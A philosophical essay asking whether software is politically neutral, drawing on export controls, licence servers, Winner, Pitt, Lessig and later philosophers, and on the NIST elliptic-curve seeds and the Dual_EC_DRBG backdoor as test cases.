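1. Governments and vendors restrict some software for political reasons.
2. If people restrict something for political reasons, the thing itself is political.
3. Therefore that software is political, and not a neutral tool.

Many rules restricting software are political choices, including the 2025 letters on chip-design software. But this doesn't show that software is not neutral, because people can restrict a neutral thing for political reasons. The US government restricted exports of ethane in the same few weeks of 2025, and that doesn't show that ethane is political. Sanctions also freeze money, though a dollar in a sanctioned ministry's account is the same as any other dollar.

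The argument also has an odd consequence. If a political restriction made software political, Synopsys's programs would have stopped being neutral when the restriction began in late May 2025 and become neutral again when it ended on 2 July, without any change to their code.

A better argument would have to connect the restriction to something about the program. Philosophers disagree about whether that is possible, because some think artefacts cannot contain values. Their debate has mostly been about guns, bridges and benches.

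### Pitt's defence of the neutrality thesis

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the fullest defence of the neutrality thesis in a 2014 essay that took its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". As Miller reconstructs the argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), Pitt holds that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could find those values by examining the artefacts. Since they cannot, he concludes that artefacts contain values only in a trivial sense, or not at all.

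Pitt's main example is a drawing of a low bridge that a city planner supposedly designed to keep out buses. He argued that a critic asked to find the planner's values in the drawing can only point to the height of the bridge. The values aren't visible in the finished bridge either, which is stone and pavement, and Pitt asked what colour they were and how much they weighed. He also noted that people see different things in the same object. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a route to a professional career.

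Pitt accepted that engineers make value judgements, for instance when they weigh the cost of a ceiling against its safety. But he thought it trivial to call technology value-laden on that basis, because all human decisions involve such judgements. He also worried that people would blame machines for their own actions, and wrote, "You choose to use this machine to commit that act".

Pitt's challenge is easier to meet for software than for bridges. A program may contain a line that stops it from running in Iran, and an engineer can point to that line. Pitt could reply that the line only compares two pieces of text, and that a vendor could use it to enforce a sanction, a tax rule or a sales territory. One has to ask the people who wrote the line to know which of these it is for.

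### Winner, Lessig and Rogaway on technology and power

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that artefacts can "embody specific forms of power and authority", and described two ways this happens.

In the first kind of case, someone uses a design to settle a dispute. Winner's best-known example, which Pitt later attacked, is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep buses, and with them many poor and Black New Yorkers, away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, partly because the parkways' rules already barred buses.

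Winner also described a Chicago factory where, in the 1880s, the owner Cyrus McCormick installed expensive moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, so efficiency could not explain why he bought them. McCormick abandoned them after three years, by which time he had broken the skilled workers' union.

In the second kind of case Winner described, a technology requires a particular political arrangement, or at least fits one much better than others. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which needs a strict chain of command whoever owns it.

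The American law professor Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that four things regulate what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture. On the internet, the architecture is code. Lessig compared two university networks of the 1990s. Anyone at Chicago could plug a computer into a socket and use the internet anonymously, while Harvard required users to register their machines first and allowed only members of the university to do so. No law required either arrangement. The universities' administrators had made different choices, which engineers then built into the networks.

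A person can break a law and argue about it in court afterwards, but a program can prevent the act altogether, and the user may never learn that someone decided to block it. Because voters do not choose programmers, Lessig wanted people to ask who writes the rules built into software.

After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the NSA's surveillance, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway (2015) made a similar argument about his own field in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*. He wrote that "cryptography rearranges power" because it determines who can do what. He distinguished overt politics, such as signing a manifesto against nuclear weapons, from implicit politics, in which scientists change power relations as a by-product of technical work. On this view, cryptographers can have a large political effect even if they never vote.

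Two ways of managing keys illustrate Rogaway's point. In ordinary public-key encryption, users can create their own private keys. In identity-based encryption, a person's email address can serve as the public key, which is convenient, but a central authority must create the private keys and can therefore read everyone's messages. Both systems hide messages from outsiders, but identity-based encryption gives the authority much more power. Rosenbloom, in *Cryptography and Collective Power*, adds that cryptography has both helped and hindered grassroots organisers, so it does not always shift power towards the weak.

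A defender of neutrality can accept that software affects who has power. A flood can change the balance of power between two armies, but floods have no values. To refute Pitt, a critic also has to show that a program contains a value.

### Recent replies to Pitt

Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if it has a feature that it needs for a value-laden function and that nothing else reasonably justifies. He discusses city benches with bars that stop homeless people from lying down. The test can be hard to apply, because a city can reply that the bars help elderly people stand up.

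In *Technology and Neutrality*, Sybren Heyndels (2023) agrees with Miller that Pitt is wrong but rejects some of Miller's reasons. Miller argued that embedded values are often hard to notice, but Heyndels replies that this does not make them impossible to find. Someone who cannot program could not tell from Twitter's code whether it promotes its owner's posts, but a programmer might.

Heyndels thinks Pitt's real mistake was to treat artefacts as mere physical objects. A list of a hammer's dimensions and materials does not explain what it means for the hammer to be broken, because that depends on what a hammer is for. Researchers can discover an artefact's functions from evidence such as designers' papers and records of its use. If one of those functions is to protect or exclude people, they have also found a value.

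Heyndels also includes harmful functions that nobody intended. In 2009 a video showed an HP camera following a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels argues that such a product can work against fairness even if its makers didn't mean to exclude anyone, and that they may be to blame for their ignorance.

In 2021, the philosopher Michael Klenk objected to theories that derive an artefact's values from its designer's intentions. He argued that intentions are often hard to discover, and that these theories imply an artefact's values could never change, however people came to use it. He proposed looking instead at affordances, the actions that an object makes more likely in particular circumstances. On this view, an assault rifle and a sponge carry different values because they make different actions more likely.

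### What item-based controls assume

End-user controls fit the neutrality thesis well, because they depend on who the buyer is. Item-based controls fit it less well, because they restrict the software itself. In the 1990s, US export rules on encryption applied to honest foreigners as well as criminals, because officials expected that more people would hide messages from the NSA if strong encryption spread. That expectation makes sense only if having a program changes what people do, so a government that imposes such a control cannot consistently claim that tools make no difference.

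The same disagreement appears in American arguments over guns. *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts the National Rifle Association's view of guns as "innocent means" with the view that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one where they don't. An essay published by IEET, a technology think tank, similarly argues that guns make people more likely to die in a particular way.

A defender of neutrality can also accept that easier access to a tool makes some acts more likely. Some governments restrict ammonium nitrate fertiliser because terrorists have used it in bombs. Easier access may lead to more bombings, but the fertiliser does not contain the bombers' wish to kill. Pitt's thesis is about where values are found, not about what effects a tool has. Officials may also be wrong about how access affects the number of bombings.

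This reply answers anyone who thinks that a control proves its target has values. It is less effective against Klenk, who holds that an object carries a value if people have reason to value or condemn its tendencies. But on that view fertiliser would carry one value for feeding people and another for helping bombers, and almost every tool would carry a similar mixture. Klenk therefore needs a way to tell strong tendencies from weak ones, and later work has proposed grading affordances by their force.

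The case for neutrality is much stronger for some software than for other software. It is strong for an exploit, because a researcher's exploit differs from a spy's only in its purpose. It is much weaker for a system for mass surveillance of internet traffic. A democratic government with proper warrants might use such a system well, but its owner can do little with it except watch people.

### When a policy becomes part of the program

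Restrictions can also change the software itself. Engineers added export-grade ciphers to web software to satisfy American rules, and Anthropic added a new classifier before Fable 5 returned. In each case, the software gained a component because of a government's policy or objections.

Miller argues that values in technology matter partly because they outlast the people who put them there. In 2016, 1970s computers that used eight-inch floppy disks still helped control the US nuclear arsenal. Organisations hesitate to replace such systems, partly because nobody remembers what every line of code is for. Export-grade ciphers fit this argument well, because they outlived the policy behind them by 15 years.

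The defender of neutrality replies that the policy's values belonged to officials, not to the cipher. A 40-bit key is just a short number, and a teacher could use the same cipher to show students how to search for a key. By 2015 the weakness exposed even the NSA's own website, which the defender can cite as evidence that the cipher did not carry the agency's values.

That outcome is a problem for theories based on designers' intentions. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, for example, argue that a sea dyke embodies safety because engineers designed it to keep people safe and it can do so. By the same reasoning, export-grade ciphers would still have embodied American surveillance in 2015. Klenk's account fits better because it depends on what the ciphers made likely, and that had changed. In the early 1990s they mainly helped rich states to eavesdrop, but by 2015 they helped almost anyone who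 could intercept a connection. Heyndels can also explain the change, because he counts later users' purposes as well as the designer's. But if a cipher's value depends on the price of computing, some of that value lies outside the program, which is close to Pitt's view.

Lotus Notes is a harder case for Pitt. The attachment that let the US government recover part of each document's key passes Miller's test, because giving one government access to foreigners' documents is a value-laden function and the attachment had no other purpose. An engineer could have pointed to its exact place in the file, and the company had published an explanation of what it was for.

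Pitt could still insist that only people hold values, and that the attachment merely carried out the wishes of the US government. The disagreement is then largely about the word "value". Both sides accept that Lotus Notes treated the US government differently from every other reader, and that it would have continued to do so even if everyone who negotiated the deal had changed their minds.

But the evidence comes from the design, not from the restriction, and many restricted programs contain no such component.

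### Programs that need permission to run

Unlike a hammer, which works for anyone who picks it up, a lot of commercial software works only after contacting a licence server, a computer that checks whether the user has permission. Hosted software stays on the supplier's computers. In both cases the supplier can refuse a customer long after the sale, so the product includes a way of deciding who may use it.

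Some physical goods now work the same way. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it ended up in Chechnya, where it would not start because someone had locked it remotely.

A defender of neutrality can compare the licence check to a lock on a door, which opens for anyone the owner gives a key. A check that shuts out an Iranian student could equally shut out a thief or a customer who has not paid. On this view, the political choice is in the list of permitted users, which the supplier can change without altering the program on the customer's computer.

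The defender is right about the list but overlooks the lock, which lets whoever controls the server stop every user. The author of a copy that runs independently cannot do this. The supplier has that power no matter who is on the list, even if it never refuses anyone. Customers know this, and some European governments have started moving to software they can run themselves.

This makes the licence server similar to Winner's second kind of political technology, since it creates a relationship of authority regardless of who is in charge. The match is imperfect because most software can do its main job without a licence server. A company could sell a drawing program that runs without permission, as many once did. Choosing whether to require a licence server is more like choosing between Chicago's network and Harvard's.

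An AI model performs the same calculations whether its developer publishes the weights or keeps them on its own servers, but only the hosted version lets the developer cut off a user. One can therefore consider the model neutral but not the service.

Heyndels makes a similar point about technology in general. Neutrality is much harder to defend if "technology" includes the organisations and people that run a system, because people have values. But a licence check is part of the program, so it counts as technology even for a defender of neutrality who thinks that definition favours the critic too much. It would give the supplier power over users even if the supplier's staff had no political views.

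Licence checks and hosting are thus better evidence against neutrality than anything in the list of controlled items, because designing software this way makes it possible to restrict people one by one. Contrary to the original argument, the restriction itself does not make the software political.

### The unexplained numbers in the elliptic-curve standards

People can also suspect a political design where there is none. In 2000 the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. In the most widely used group, each curve has an equation of the form

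*y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − 3*x* + *b*

with the arithmetic done modulo a large prime number. The designers derived *b* from a "seed", a string of 20 bytes, by putting it through a hash function. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, this was supposed to show that nobody had picked *b* for a hidden weakness.

But the NSA had supplied the seeds, and Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the agency did not explain them. If the NSA had known of a rare type of weak curve, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could find the exact words.

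In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic found the real origin of the seeds with the help of the company's Claude model. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing his own version of the procedure. For the popular curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the generator's 1,842nd candidate became the published seed.

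The discovery greatly limits how much the NSA could have manipulated the choice. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously assumed that the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates that followed. This gives

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2<sup>30</sup> possible choices.

In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a hypothetical attack that needed about 2<sup>70</sup> choices, roughly a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the discovery rules out that attack.

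The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the designers skipped the others. Valsorda suspects a bug, or that the random numbers were also used for something else, and his generous assumption of 16 candidates allows for the skipped seeds. The calculation also does not rule out a weakness so common that a billion tries would find it. But researchers have studied these curves for more than 25 years without finding one, and Anthropic notes that most of them already trusted the curves.

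The suspicion was reasonable because, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who knew a secret number connecting the points could predict the generator's later output from a small sample and work out keys that depended on it.

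Nobody could have found that secret by reading the code. The code would have been identical if the NSA had chosen the points at random, without knowing how they were connected. This supports Klenk's complaint that design intentions can be invisible. It also gives Pitt some support, since the crucial difference was what the agency knew. Heyndels could answer that evidence can also come from outside the artefact. In this case, researchers warned about the possible backdoor in 2007, and the documents Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened their suspicion.

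Dual_EC_DRBG also shows that restrictions are a poor guide to whether software has a political design. The NSA could benefit from the backdoor only if other people used the generator, so the agency had good reason to encourage its spread. Anyone could read the standard. At the same time, American companies needed permission to export some encryption products that had no backdoor.

The curves are a good example for defenders of neutrality. An intelligence agency supplied them, but they protect a dissident's messages and a general's equally well. Still, Valsorda notes that speculation about how the seeds were chosen harmed confidence in sound systems. The NSA could have prevented much of that harm by writing down how it chose them.

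### Which versions of neutrality survive

People who call software neutral may mean several different things, and each claim leaves developers with different responsibilities.

| Claim | How well it holds up | What the developer answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Tools make no difference to what people do | False for many programs, as item-based controls assume | Only the developer's own use |
| Only people can hold values | Survives, as a view about what values are | The developer's own choices, including misuse they could foresee |
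| No tool can have a value built into it | Fails if a built-in purpose counts as a value, as in Lotus Notes | If it fails, the purposes built into the design as well |
| Some tools favour no particular purpose | Survives, but one has to check each program | Mainly warnings and the choice of customers |

Heyndels treats the neutrality thesis as the claim that no artefact could embody a moral value, so one good counterexample is enough to refute it. Critics can therefore reject the thesis while accepting that a sorting program or a calculator is neutral. He also considers a weaker thesis, that artefacts contain opposing values that cancel out. He doubts that anyone could calculate this, and there is no obvious way to subtract the good done by an encrypted messenger from the harm.

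Miller thinks the choice between these views has serious moral consequences. He cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians' belief that their work was morally neutral. Miller argues that people should not make a thing that has an evil purpose built into it, even in an emergency, but that if the thing is neutral, they have to weigh its possible good uses against the bad ones, which gives them a weaker reason to refuse.

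He is right that people use the neutrality thesis as an excuse, but the excuse does not follow from the thesis. Pitt wanted to keep the blame on people, and that includes developers. A company that sells spyware to a government known for jailing journalists is responsible for that sale even if the program is neutral. If the spyware is neutral, the company should have chosen its customers more carefully, but if the harm is part of the design, it may have been wrong to build the product at all.

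How much control a developer keeps also matters. It would be unfair to blame a programmer who published an encryption tool in 1991 for a criminal's use of it in 1995, because the programmer could not prevent it. A company that hosts a model can cut off a criminal's access. Miller argues that new abilities create new duties, using the example of judges at the early modern Olympics, who decided sprint races by eye but had to use photo-finish cameras once they became available. Similarly, a supplier that builds its product so that it can refuse users should expect governments and the public to demand that it do so, and it can no longer say that what customers do is beyond its control.
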